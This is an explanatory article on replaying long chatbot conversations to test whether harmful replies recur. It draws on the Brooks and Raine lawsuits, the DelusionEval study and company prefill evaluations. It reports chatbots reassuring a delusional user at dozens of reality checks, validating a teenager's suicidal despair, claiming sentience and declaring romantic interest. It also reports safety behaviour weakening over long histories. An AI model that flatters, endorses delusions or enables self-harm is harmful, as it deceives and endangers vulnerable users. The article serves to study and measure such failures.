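# Replaying long chatbot conversations to test whether a harmful course of events recurs

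## The incidents, and four questions a replay could answer

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that continues a text with words likely to follow it. Some people talk to a chatbot for weeks or months, and since 2025 several of them, or their families, have sued OpenAI over delusions and suicides that they attribute to those conversations. Where the messages survive, an investigator can run part of the event again, which is possible for few accidents. The investigator gives a language model the recorded messages, or has a stand-in for the user hold the conversation again, and checks whether the harmful replies recur. The aim is usually to learn whether the same thing would happen again, but that question can mean at least four things, and a replay can answer some of them far better than others.

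### Allan Brooks and Adam Raine

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian who had founded a recruiting business, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi in simple terms. He spent more than 300 hours on the product over 21 days, according to the *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words. It moved from pi to a theory that numbers change over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics", and then to the claim that the theory could break the encryption protecting global payments. Brooks came to believe this and emailed warnings to the National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies, which ChatGPT helped him draft. His lawyers say he had shown no earlier sign of mental illness.

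His lawyers count more than 50 times that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and they allege that it reassured him every time. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, the reply began "Not even remotely crazy". On 19 May he wrote that his brother suspected some sort of mania, and ChatGPT answered that he was neither manic nor delusional. He gave up the belief only after he described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance of its being true at "approaching 0%". All this comes from his side of a lawsuit, though the filing reproduces several of the replies with their date and time.

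Steven Adler, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, later studied the Brooks chats in full. He ran OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label each reply for a given behaviour, on one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, the classifiers flagged 83% of the replies for over-validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that the user was unique. Adler noted that the shares vary between conversations, so these figures do not describe the whole three weeks. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

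Adam Raine's case ran longer. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The following account is their side's allegation, taken from Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025). Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and by late autumn was confiding in it about his anxiety. Thousands of chats followed, and by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. The lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They also say that the number of messages OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. They allege that ChatGPT validated his despair, gave him information that helped him plan his death, and discouraged him from opening up to his mother. They acknowledge that some replies suggested he seek help, but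 allege that the harmful conversation then continued.

OpenAI has denied responsibility in its court filings, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports the company's argument that, to the extent that anything can count as a cause of the death, Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

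On the day the Raines filed suit, OpenAI published a statement that bears on both cases, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against the safeguards. A company has little reason to volunteer a weakness it doubts is real, so the claim that the safeguards weaken deserves some trust. OpenAI didn't say how much they weaken, or after how many messages. Even so, a test that opens a fresh chat and sends one alarming message examines ChatGPT in the condition where, by the company's own account, it works best. Testing how it behaves after 500 messages requires supplying those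 messages, and a recorded conversation is the obvious source.

### What goes into a reply

A language model doesn't store the conversation between messages. For each new reply, the software feeds it the whole conversation again, including its own earlier replies, and the model extends that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What ChatGPT wrote to Brooks early in a chat was therefore part of the input for everything it wrote later in that chat. As praise accumulates in the text, further praise can become more likely.

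A model can reread only as much text as fits in its context window, the most it can take in at one time. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or condense something, often the oldest part. A million words is several times more than fits in the window of GPT-4o, the model Brooks used. For a late reply in a very long chat, an investigator would therefore need to know which part of the history the model still received.

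The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One unlikely word near the start of a reply can change the rest of it, so the same history can lead to a warning on one try and flattery on the next. The recorded reply is only one of those the model could have given. A single replay therefore can't establish how often the model answers carefully, since one careful answer could come from a model that does so nine times in ten or only three.

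A transcript may omit some of the model's input. Companies usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. ChatGPT can also draw on memories, which are details from a user's earlier chats. Brooks's lawyers point out that OpenAI had extended this feature in April 2025, a month before the conversations about mathematics began. If the software added such details to Brooks's chats, replaying only the visible messages would give the model a different input from the one that produced the original replies.

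Three terms help describe exactly what a replay repeats. A turn is one message, by the user or by the chatbot. The prefix is everything in a conversation before the point where the investigator requests a new reply. For the answer about Brooks's brother, the prefix runs from the start of that chat through his message of 19 May. A trajectory is the whole course of a conversation, with both sides' messages in order. Brooks and Raine each used many separate chats, so any mention of "the trajectory" in these cases has to specify whether it means one chat or the entire series.

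The endpoint is the event that counts as the harm having recurred, and the investigator must set it before the test. For Brooks, it could be the first reply that calls his theory revolutionary, the moment he states that he believes it, or his first email to a security agency. A test that uses the flattering reply as its endpoint will find recurrence far more often than one that uses the email, even if the conversations are identical. The harm in the Raine case was a death, which a replay cannot contain, so the endpoint must be something that a chatbot or a user writes. Connecting that text to the death requires another kind of evidence.

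### Four readings of "would it happen again?"

With these terms the question splits as follows.

1. The next-reply question: would the model give a similar reply at this point of this history?
2. The rerun question: would this user and this model, starting again, end up in the same place?
3. The population question: how often would users like this one do so?
4. The avoidability question: would the harm have failed to occur had the model answered differently?

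The four questions can have different answers in the Brooks case. The next-reply question at the turn of 19 May comes after some two weeks of conversation, much of which ChatGPT had spent praising the theory. If the same model were given the same input 100 times, nearly all the replies might well tell Brooks that he was not delusional. Adler's percentages make this plausible but don't establish it, because they describe the single reply that occurred at each point in one conversation, whereas the next-reply question is about many replies sampled at the same point.

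The rerun question is whether the same events would recur if the conversation started again from Brooks's question about pi. ChatGPT first answered with an ordinary definition and an offer of a diagram, and nothing in that answer leads towards the National Security Agency. Over the three weeks that followed, each of ChatGPT's replies was a random draw, and Brooks chose what to write after each one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that at each of 50 reality checks the model had a 98% chance of reassuring him, given that it had reassured him every time before, and that one honest answer would have ended the affair. The chance of it reassuring him all 50 times is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the whole course of events would probably not recur, even though each single reassurance almost certainly would.

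The weak point of that calculation is its assumption that one honest answer would have ended the episode, which it may not have. Brooks evidently kept asking, and he might have taken a sceptical reply as a reason to refine the theory and ask again the next morning. If so, many paths lead to the same endpoint, and a rerun could be likely to reach it even if the model gave a sound answer at some of the checks. We can't tell from the transcript which assumption is right, because it only shows how Brooks responded to reassurance.

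Brooks's earlier use of ChatGPT offers a weak hint. He began using it not long after its release in November 2022, often for recipes and film recommendations, as The Logic reports, and by his own account he had no trouble of this kind until May 2025. But he was mostly asking about other things, and the product had changed, so those years were not reruns of the same model. Besides extending the memory feature, OpenAI had released an update in April 2025 that it then withdrew as overly flattering, and Brooks's lawyers argue that the withdrawal did not fix the problem. A true rerun is impossible in any case, because Brooks now knows how the events turned out and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

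Answering the population question first requires defining which users count as similar to Brooks. They might be everyone who asks a chatbot about pi, or people with no psychiatric history who spend ten hours a day on a theory of their own. The rate could be tiny in the first group and alarming in the second, and neither rate would be the probability for Brooks himself.

The available counts do not show how often long chatbot conversations lead to harm. Brooks's lawyers cite an OpenAI report of October 2025 that puts the share of weekly users with indicators consistent with mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts at 0.07%, or about 560,000 people out of 800 million. That figure includes people who were ill before they used the app as well as any who became ill through using it. Nolan mentions at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after lengthy chatbot conversations. Stanford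 HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a Stanford study of transcripts from 19 people, one of whom died by suicide. These last two counts cover only cases that came to someone's attention, and calculating a rate would also require the number of similar users who talked to a chatbot just as long and came to no harm.

Brooks's case comes close to a natural test of the avoidability question, since his belief collapsed after a different chatbot, Gemini, gave him a different answer. But it does not show that the same answer from ChatGPT in the first week would have prevented all the harm. Gemini was a different model, and it received his description of the discovery without the weeks of mutual encouragement that ChatGPT had in its input. By then the agencies had not written back, and he was already looking for a second opinion. His brother's doubts had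 not stopped him on 19 May, when he had ChatGPT to explain them away. His lawyers state that the damage to his career, finances and relationships had already happened by the time Gemini's answer freed him from the belief, so a different reply may end a delusion too late to prevent the harm.

The next-reply question is the only one of the four that requires no guess about what the user would have done. The recorded prefix already contains every message he had written by then, so an investigator only has to add a model to continue it.

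## Replaying a fixed conversation history

Fixed-history replay answers the next-reply question by experiment. The investigator gives a model the recorded conversation up to a chosen point, both sides included, and generates only the next reply. One round has five steps:

1. Cut the transcript just before one of the chatbot's replies. The prefix then ends with a message from the user.
2. Submit the prefix to the model under test, with every message labelled as the user's or the chatbot's.
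3. Sample one reply.
4. Have a judge decide, by a rule fixed in advance, whether the reply shows the behaviour in question. The judge can be a person or another language model.
5. Set the new reply aside, return to the original transcript and make the next cut there.

The fifth step keeps the history fixed. Suppose the investigator tests the reply to Brooks's message about his brother, and the model urges him to see a doctor. The investigator records this careful reply but leaves it out of the next round's prefix, which again contains ChatGPT's actual answer of 19 May and what Brooks wrote after reading it.

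The second step relies on the model's API, the interface programs use to send it text. The API accepts a list of labelled messages. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) point out in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that an inserted history reaches the model in exactly the same form as one it generated itself. The model under test therefore continues from ChatGPT's old replies as if they were its own.

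If h is the prefix, each round is one draw from a yes-or-no variable with probability

p(h) = P(reply shows the behaviour | h, model, settings).

The settings include any system prompt and the temperature, a number that controls how often the software picks less likely words. The probability p(h) applies only to the exact history h. Deleting one flattering reply from the prefix, or adding a day of earlier chat, may give a different probability. p(h) also does not measure how likely h was to arise.

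### From one reply to a curve

A single round yields a yes or a no. To estimate p(h), the investigator repeats steps two to four at the same cut. If 35 of 50 replies tell Brooks that he is not delusional, the estimate is 70%. The 95% interval (by Wilson's formula for proportions) runs from about 56% to 81%, so the true rate could plausibly be 60% or 80%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 320 replies. Even 50 careful replies in a row don't prove the model safe at that point, because the upper limit for p(h) is still about 7%, which matters if a user keeps asking.

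The formula applies because the replies at one cut are independent draws from the same prefix. It accounts only for random variation in those draws and leaves out the judge's mistakes, which more sampling doesn't reduce. For example, if a judge catches 80% of the reassuring replies, wrongly flags 10% of the others, and flags 70% of all replies, the true share of reassuring replies is about 86%, since 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 ≈ 0.70. To measure the judge's error rates, the investigator needs people to label some of the same replies.

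The investigator can repeat the sampling at every chatbot reply, or at every tenth, and plot the rates as a curve along the transcript. In an invented example, a model reassures Brooks in 5 of 50 tries (10%) at his first reality check, 20 of 50 (40%) a week later and 35 of 50 (70%) on 19 May. The intervals for the first and last rates (4 to 21% and 56 to 81%) are so far apart that chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. The investigator can then closely read the pages where the curve is steepest. A curve that starts high would suggest that the model flatters people regardless of the earlier conversation.

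Each point on the curve is based on a fixed record of the conversation up to then. In the example, the model would probably have answered well at the first reality check, but the prefix for 19 May contains the reassurance ChatGPT gave at that check. The three rates therefore don't describe one conversation that this model would have had.

The curve also doesn't separate the effect of the history from the effect of the latest message. By 19 May the history was longer, but Brooks was also sending different messages, and some messages are more likely to draw reassurance than others. To isolate the effect of the history, an experimenter has to keep the last message the same and vary only what comes before it. Both academic studies below did this, though each collected only one reply at nearly every point.

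### DelusionEval

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a replay test from the chats of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. The chats contained 391,562 messages, and GPT-4o had written nearly nine in ten of the chatbot messages. The team split the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 chatbot behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, declaring romantic interest and discouraging self-harm. For each behaviour, they selected windows in which the original chatbot had shown it often, and eight researchers checked these by hand. This left 589 distinct histories with 12,591 messages, and some histories were used for more than one behaviour.

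A window with ten user messages yields ten prompts. The first contains only the opening user message, the second adds the recorded reply and the next user message, and so on. The model under test answers each prompt once.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored every reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the team converted the score to a yes or no with a cut-off of 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behaviour. In an earlier comparison by the same research group, this judging method agreed with the human majority in 77.9% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.566.

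Those errors can't be spread evenly. If the judge flagged a fifth of all replies that didn't dismiss counter-evidence, GPT-5.4 could not have scored 0.2% for that behaviour. The researchers also chose the cut-offs to keep false alarms down, so missed cases probably make up much of the error, and the true rates of some behaviours may be higher than the published ones.

With one reply per prefix, the test can't establish what a model usually does at any single point. It gives an average per-turn rate, which is the number of flagged replies divided by the number of replies tested for that behaviour. For endorsing a delusion, the rate covers roughly 480 replies across 50 windows. An average of 37% could come from a model that has a 37% chance of giving a flagged reply at every point, or from one that always gives a flagged reply at 37% of the points and never at the rest. The difference hardly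 matters to someone choosing between products, but it is crucial to someone asking about Brooks on 19 May, and only repeated sampling at that point can settle it.

The team tested 16 models, two of them in two reasoning settings. The table gives results for seven of the models as percentages of replies. The last row gives the results for the recorded replies.

| | Endorses delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
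|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Given the same histories, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in about one in 80 replies and Grok 4.20 in nearly two in three. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Every model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, even GPT-4o, which had written most of the recorded replies. This second gap has several possible causes.

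The models rank differently depending on the behaviour measured. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed a delusion, but it also discouraged self-harm less often than any other model tested. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 declared romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour was 2.6 points lower when it reasoned at length before answering, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

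Some of the 16 behaviours are harmless on their own. For example, a reply congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety counted as positive affirmation, so GPT-5.4's 61.7% rate for that behaviour is no cause for alarm. Rates for single behaviours are easier to interpret than the broad category averages, which combine positive affirmation with behaviours such as dismissing counter-evidence.

The team selected windows in which the behaviour was frequent, so none of the rates estimate how often GPT-5.4 or Grok behaves this way with users in general. The rates also depend on few people. One participant supplied 99 windows and another supplied three, and the windows for discouraging self-harm come from only six participants. When Moore and colleagues left out each participant in turn, the direction of the main comparisons between models of the same family stayed the same, which is some reassurance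 that no single person's chats produced those results.

### How much history to include

Twenty messages is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in the cases that prompted this research. Moore and colleagues kept the main windows short so that people could check the text by hand and remove identifying details. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, they added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each window. The window itself, including the user's last message, stayed the same as the history before it grew.

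For users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them. A reply without discouragement isn't always a lapse, since the user may have changed the subject, but this is equally true with and without the extra messages.

One weakness of the comparison is that it uses different cases at different depths. At each depth, the team kept only replies that had that many earlier messages, so at zero it kept them all. The 41.1% therefore comes from replies deep inside long conversations, whereas the 30.0% also includes replies from near the start. If the deep cases are inherently harder, that explains part of the 11-point difference. For delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, the team also compared the same set of windows at every depth, but the self-harm figure has no such check.

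A longer history usually contains more bad replies, and the model might simply be imitating them. To separate this from sheer length, the team fitted a regression of the form

rate = a + b × (added messages / 100) + c × (share of earlier chatbot replies showing the behaviour / 0.1).

With that share held constant, each additional 100 messages was associated with about 4 points more delusional behaviour, about 6 points more relationship behaviour (such as declarations of love) and about 4 points less discouragement of harm. Length had no distinguishable effect on flattery or on helping the user to do harm. Imitation of earlier bad replies therefore doesn't fully explain these changes. The rest could be due to length itself or to something else that builds up over a long chat, such as the user's increasingly intense messages, which the regression doesn't include.

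Nicholls and colleagues found that the direction of the effect depends on the model. Their transcript came from a role-play rather than a real victim. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, and talked to GPT-5 Instant through the ordinary ChatGPT product. The conversation ran for 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens, and by the end the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious.

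Five models then received none of this history, its first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a test message that the researchers wrote. In one message Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he describes his reflection as a malevolent being. The researchers used twelve such messages at all three history lengths. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and on four protective ones, such as challenging it. The averages gave a risk score and a safety score. The raters agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 on the replies that three of them scored.

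GPT-4o's mean risk score rose from 0.77 without history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. With no history, it denied being conscious when Lee asked, but after the full history it called itself "an emergent mind". Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 without history, and its scores didn't vary significantly with the length of the history.

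The same text made the other two models more protective. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79. Without the history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated a delusional claim as a metaphor or a philosophical question. With it, the model quoted Lee's earlier statements back to him as reasons for concern.

The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they did know how much history it had received. Raters who expected long histories to do damage might have scored accordingly, but that expectation probably wouldn't produce opposite trends in different models. A bigger worry is that the results rest on one invented user and 12 test messages. The GPT-4o in the study was the original May 2024 version, a year older than the one Brooks talked to.

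Using several scores mattered. After 50 turns of history, Gemini told Lee to stay on his mood stabilisers, saying that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. A judge checking only whether the reply advised him to stop his medication would mark it as safe, while a judge checking whether it endorsed the delusion would mark it as harmful.

Nicholls and colleagues took a single reply for each of their 200 combinations of model, history and test message. To check whether one reply was enough, they generated five more for each of two combinations. Claude's additional replies all took the same stance as the first. Of Grok's five replies to a veiled suicidal message after the full history, four affirmed the idea and one hedged, which is compatible with a true affirmation rate from about 38% to 96%. Both models also had fairly consistent profiles, so the check shows little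 about less consistent models. The results give some reason to think that a model's stance at a given point is stable across tries, but five tries are too few for a contested reply in a real case.

The two studies appear to disagree about OpenAI's newer models, because more history made GPT-5.2 more protective and GPT-5.4 less so, but their baselines differ. The shortest condition in the study by Nicholls and colleagues was a single message with no history, whereas most of DelusionEval's baseline prompts already contained part of a conversation. Perhaps the first few dozen turns give a careful model evidence that something is wrong, and several hundred more make its responses less protective. Claude's safety score, which fell from 2.79 at 50 turns to 2.47 at 116, would fit that pattern. Alternatively, the difference may come from the material, since Lee's conversation escalates steadily and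 the messages added in DelusionEval may often have been mundane. Neither study followed one model through one conversation over the whole range, so both explanations remain possible.

A short excerpt can make a model look safer than it was in the long conversation, as with GPT-4o, or less careful than it would have been with more context, as with GPT-5.2. The main test should therefore use the history that the original model received, as far as anyone can reconstruct it. For GPT-4o, that history can't exceed the context window of 128,000 tokens, somewhat more than 90,000 words. Repeating the test at each cut with only the last 20 or 100 messages is also useful, because gaps in the early record matter less if the rate barely changes.

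Long histories cost more to process. DelusionEval's depth runs with GPT-5.4 took 28 passes and cost about $1,850 including the judge, compared with $100 for a single pass with GPT-4o over the short windows. Fifty replies per prefix with GPT-4o would have cost about $5,000 at the same prices. That is a lot for a survey of 16 models, but a lawsuit about one transcript needs far fewer prefixes, and the parties could easily afford fifty replies for each.

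### Replays at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies also replay fixed histories, mainly to test whether a new model can recover from an older one's mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls this prefilling. In one test, it took real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, which users had shared anonymously through a feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies and had sometimes handled the situation badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1.

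Anthropic also sent the models single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, with no conversation before them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 98.6% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 97.2%, a gap of 1.4 points, compared with 55 points in the replay. The conversation history doesn't account for all of the difference between these gaps, because the single messages were synthetic and the replayed conversations were real. Still, a test that used only opening messages would have made the two models look nearly equal.

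Anthropic's second prefilling test concerned sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The company replayed older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic and counted how often each new model corrected course. The rate was 10% for Opus 4.5, 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5, and 37% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and adds that Haiku's pushback can feel excessive to users.

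The figures are also hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't filter these conversations for inappropriate replies, so some may have contained nothing to correct. If only a fifth needed a correction, a model that corrected every one of those would score 20%. The 10% for Opus 4.5 could therefore reflect a serious weakness or a fairly good record, depending on what share of the conversations needed a correction, which the test didn't establish. An investigator replaying an incident avoids this problem by cutting the conversation at points where a careful reply would clearly have differed from the recorded one.

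OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced two sets of test conversations. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests.) One set covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI built both sets around cases in which its existing models did badly, and it used language models as judges.

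OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a mental health set of more than 1,000 challenging conversations. On this set, the August version of GPT-5 avoided disallowed replies in 27.3% of cases, and the 3 October version did so in 92.6%. The August version was at a disadvantage because OpenAI picked cases that its existing models had failed, so the improvement on ordinary conversations may be smaller.

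OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, describes these conversations as "typically very long" and "seeded with undesired behavior from past models". GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on mental health, below the October model's 94.4%.

The November document also includes new scores for older models, some of which differ from the earlier scores. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% on emotional dependence in the October document and 68.8% in the November one. OpenAI had warned that the tests might change, and a revised test is the most likely explanation. Replay scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same conversations and the same judge.

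OpenAI also measured how often undesired replies occurred among live users. On emotional dependence, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor in the replay (78.5%, down from 81.2%), but the live measurements showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. Both results can be correct because the replay covers conversations that have already gone badly wrong, which are rare in ordinary use. A model can become a little worse at getting out of such conversations and still give fewer bad replies overall.

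### Other chatbots in Brooks's conversation

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman did a small replay of this kind with Brooks's transcript for a New York Times article, which Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) excerpts. They gave parts of the transcript to other companies' chatbots to see how they would continue. In one part, Brooks writes that he never doubted ChatGPT and hadn't eaten that day. The reporters found that Claude and Gemini responded much as ChatGPT had.

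Yet Gemini had freed Brooks from his belief. The reporters thought this was largely because it had come to the conversation fresh, which it didn't do in their test. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told them that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory and to correct course.

The test gives examples but no rates, so it can't establish how often either model would have answered soberly. The version of Gemini tested also may not have been the one Brooks consulted. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the flattery was unique to ChatGPT. It also suggests that switching to another company's chatbot mid-conversation, with the history carried over, might not have helped him.

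A fixed history lets investigators compare models on the same material. If Claude and ChatGPT had each talked to Brooks for three weeks, he would have written different messages to each, and nobody could say how much of the difference in their replies was due to him. In a replay the history is identical, so with enough samples and a reliable judge, any difference in rates is due to the models. Investigators can use the same design to compare two system prompts, or the same model with and without memories from earlier chats.

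The corresponding limit is that the replay starts from a history the tested model didn't produce, so it doesn't show whether that model would have led the conversation there. When Claude takes over in the second week of Brooks's chat, the prefix already contains days of praise that Claude might not have written. Moore and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in DelusionEval, whose prefixes may put a model in a position it would never reach in a typical conversation. If a model gives the harmful reply in 90% of tries from a given cut point, that rate doesn't measure how often its conversations would reach such a point, which could be one in three or one in a million.

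## Why a model can behave better in the replay than in the record

When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o the DelusionEval histories, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the replies at the same points in the record, most of which GPT-4o had also written. The rerun also produced less sycophancy (35.5% against 62.2%), less relationship behaviour (36.0% against 67.0%) and less help with doing harm (6.7% against 11.7%). Several things can produce such a gap, so it does not by itself show that the model is safer than the transcript suggests, as a company might argue, or that the replay failed to recreate the model, as a claimant might argue.

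One reason is that other models wrote part of the record. In the selected windows, GPT-4o wrote 64% of the original replies, GPT-5 models wrote 8% and other named models wrote 2%. The remaining 26% have no model label. This explains little of the gap between the record and the rerun. Even if every reply from the other and unlabelled models had been delusional, about 78% of GPT-4o's replies would also have to be delusional for the average to reach 86.2%, assuming the delusional windows have the same mix of models. That rate is still 28 points higher than in the rerun.

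"GPT-4o" refers to several versions of the model. The team used the API version dated 20 November 2024, while ChatGPT's version kept changing, most notoriously with the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The rerun may therefore have tested a milder model than the one in the original conversations.

The rerun lacked ChatGPT's system prompt, any memories from other chats and all messages before the 20-message window. Moore and colleagues say the missing system prompt and memories are reasons their test may underestimate harmful behaviour in real products. The earlier messages probably matter too, since GPT-4o's risk score nearly tripled when Nicholls and colleagues tested it with a full history. DelusionEval favoured windows that made sense without the earlier conversation, which reduces the loss of context but doesn't eliminate it.

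### Choosing turns by their outcome

A gap can also appear when the model and its input are the same. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of giving a harmful reply at every point in every conversation. A researcher collects only the harmful replies, so 100% of the replies in the record are harmful. The researcher then samples new replies from the same model on the same histories, and half of them are harmful. The rate falls because the researcher chose the recorded replies for being harmful but counted every new reply.

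An investigator who replays Brooks's message of 19 May is in the same position. That turn attracts attention because ChatGPT's answer was bad, and nobody would have picked it for a replay if ChatGPT had told Brooks to see a doctor.

Moore and colleagues write that they expected the gap for this reason. They selected whole windows rather than single replies, and this weakens the effect. For each behaviour, they kept up to 50 windows from the tenth in which it was most frequent, lowering the cutoff for rare behaviours.

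By a rough calculation, selection could account for more than half of the gap in endorsing delusions, where the rate was 85.4% in the record and 36.7% in the rerun. Suppose that each window holds ten replies and that each reply has an independent 36.7% chance of endorsing a delusion. The tenth of windows with the most such replies would average 6.4 of them by luck alone. If only those windows were selected, the record would show 64% and a faithful rerun 37%, which would leave about 21 points of the actual gap unexplained.

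Luck alone could produce 85% only if the team had picked the most extreme windows, since only about one in 150 would contain eight or more such replies. The team could have done this, because it had thousands of windows to choose from and preferred those that showed the behaviour clearly. But assuming that the chance was the same in every history overstates how much luck could explain. If the chance varied between histories, the selected windows would mostly be those where it was high, and the rerun would also have shown a high rate. Selection therefore probably explains a large part of the gap, though not all of it.

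The results for protective behaviours are a weak check on whether selection or a more careful model explains the difference. Selection raises the recorded rate of whatever behaviour the team selected for, including good behaviour. If the replay merely made the model more careful, it would produce more protective replies than the record. The original chatbots discouraged violence in 19.1% of replies and the rerun in only 7.2%, which is consistent with selection, but those windows come from four people. For self-harm, the two rates were almost equal (28.0% and 30.0%). The largest drop was in a mostly harmless habit, summarising the user's message back to them, which fell from 75.2% to 21.7%. This suggests that the model version or its input differed in general style as well as in caution.

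Better behavior in the replay doesn't clear the model. When the conversation was recorded, the model may have been as likely to give the harmful reply as the replay suggests, or more likely. Better behavior also doesn't show that the replay is faulty, because if the turns were chosen for their bad replies, even a perfect replay would give a lower rate of bad replies than the record.

### Replaying turns that nobody chose for their replies

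An investigator can separate the causes by also replaying unselected turns and comparing how often the behaviour appears in the replay and in the record. Chance variation roughly cancels out over many such turns, so a faithful replay should reproduce the recorded rate. If the behaviour appears in 20% of both the recorded and the replayed replies, selection is the likely reason for a gap on the selected turns. If it appears in only 12% of the replayed replies, the model, its input or the judging has changed.

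The DelusionEval chats would allow this test. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which collected them, reports that the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of all their messages. In the selected windows, the rate was 81.1% in the record and 45.4% in GPT-4o's replay. Replaying a random sample from the full logs would show whether GPT-4o's rate is near 21.2% or well below it.

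Some selection bias would remain even if turns were chosen at random. All 19 participants had reported psychological harm, many came from a support group, and some had appeared in widely read news stories. People who happened to receive unusually bad replies are more likely to end up in such a sample, so their logs may overstate how often the model replies badly.

Investigators can avoid this problem by choosing turns based only on what comes before the reply. For Brooks, a good comparison set would be other people's chats with the same version of ChatGPT in May 2025, each cut off where the user asks for a reality check after several hundred messages. These histories can be as extreme as the investigator likes, because the choice doesn't depend on how the next reply turned out. Only OpenAI is likely to hold enough of them.

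A long transcript also provides a partial control of its own, if the investigator replays every reply instead of only the worst ones. Adler's classifiers flagged 83% of the replies for over-validation in a conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. Suppose a replay at all those points, with the same classifiers, averaged 40%. One might suspect that Brooks had simply been unlucky, but luck can't shift an average of 200 replies that far. Let Y be 1 if a recorded reply is flagged and 0 if not, and let p(h) be the original model's probability of a flagged reply after that history. By a standard bound (the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality), the chance that the average of Y exceeds the average of p(h) by x or more over n replies is at most

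exp(−2nx²).

With n = 200, the chance of an excess of even 23 points (x = 0.23) is less than one in a billion. Luck therefore can't explain an excess of 43 points, even for the unluckiest of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The fall to 40% would mean that the replay's model, input or judging differed from the original. With only ten replies, as in a DelusionEval window, chance could produce a large excess much more easily.

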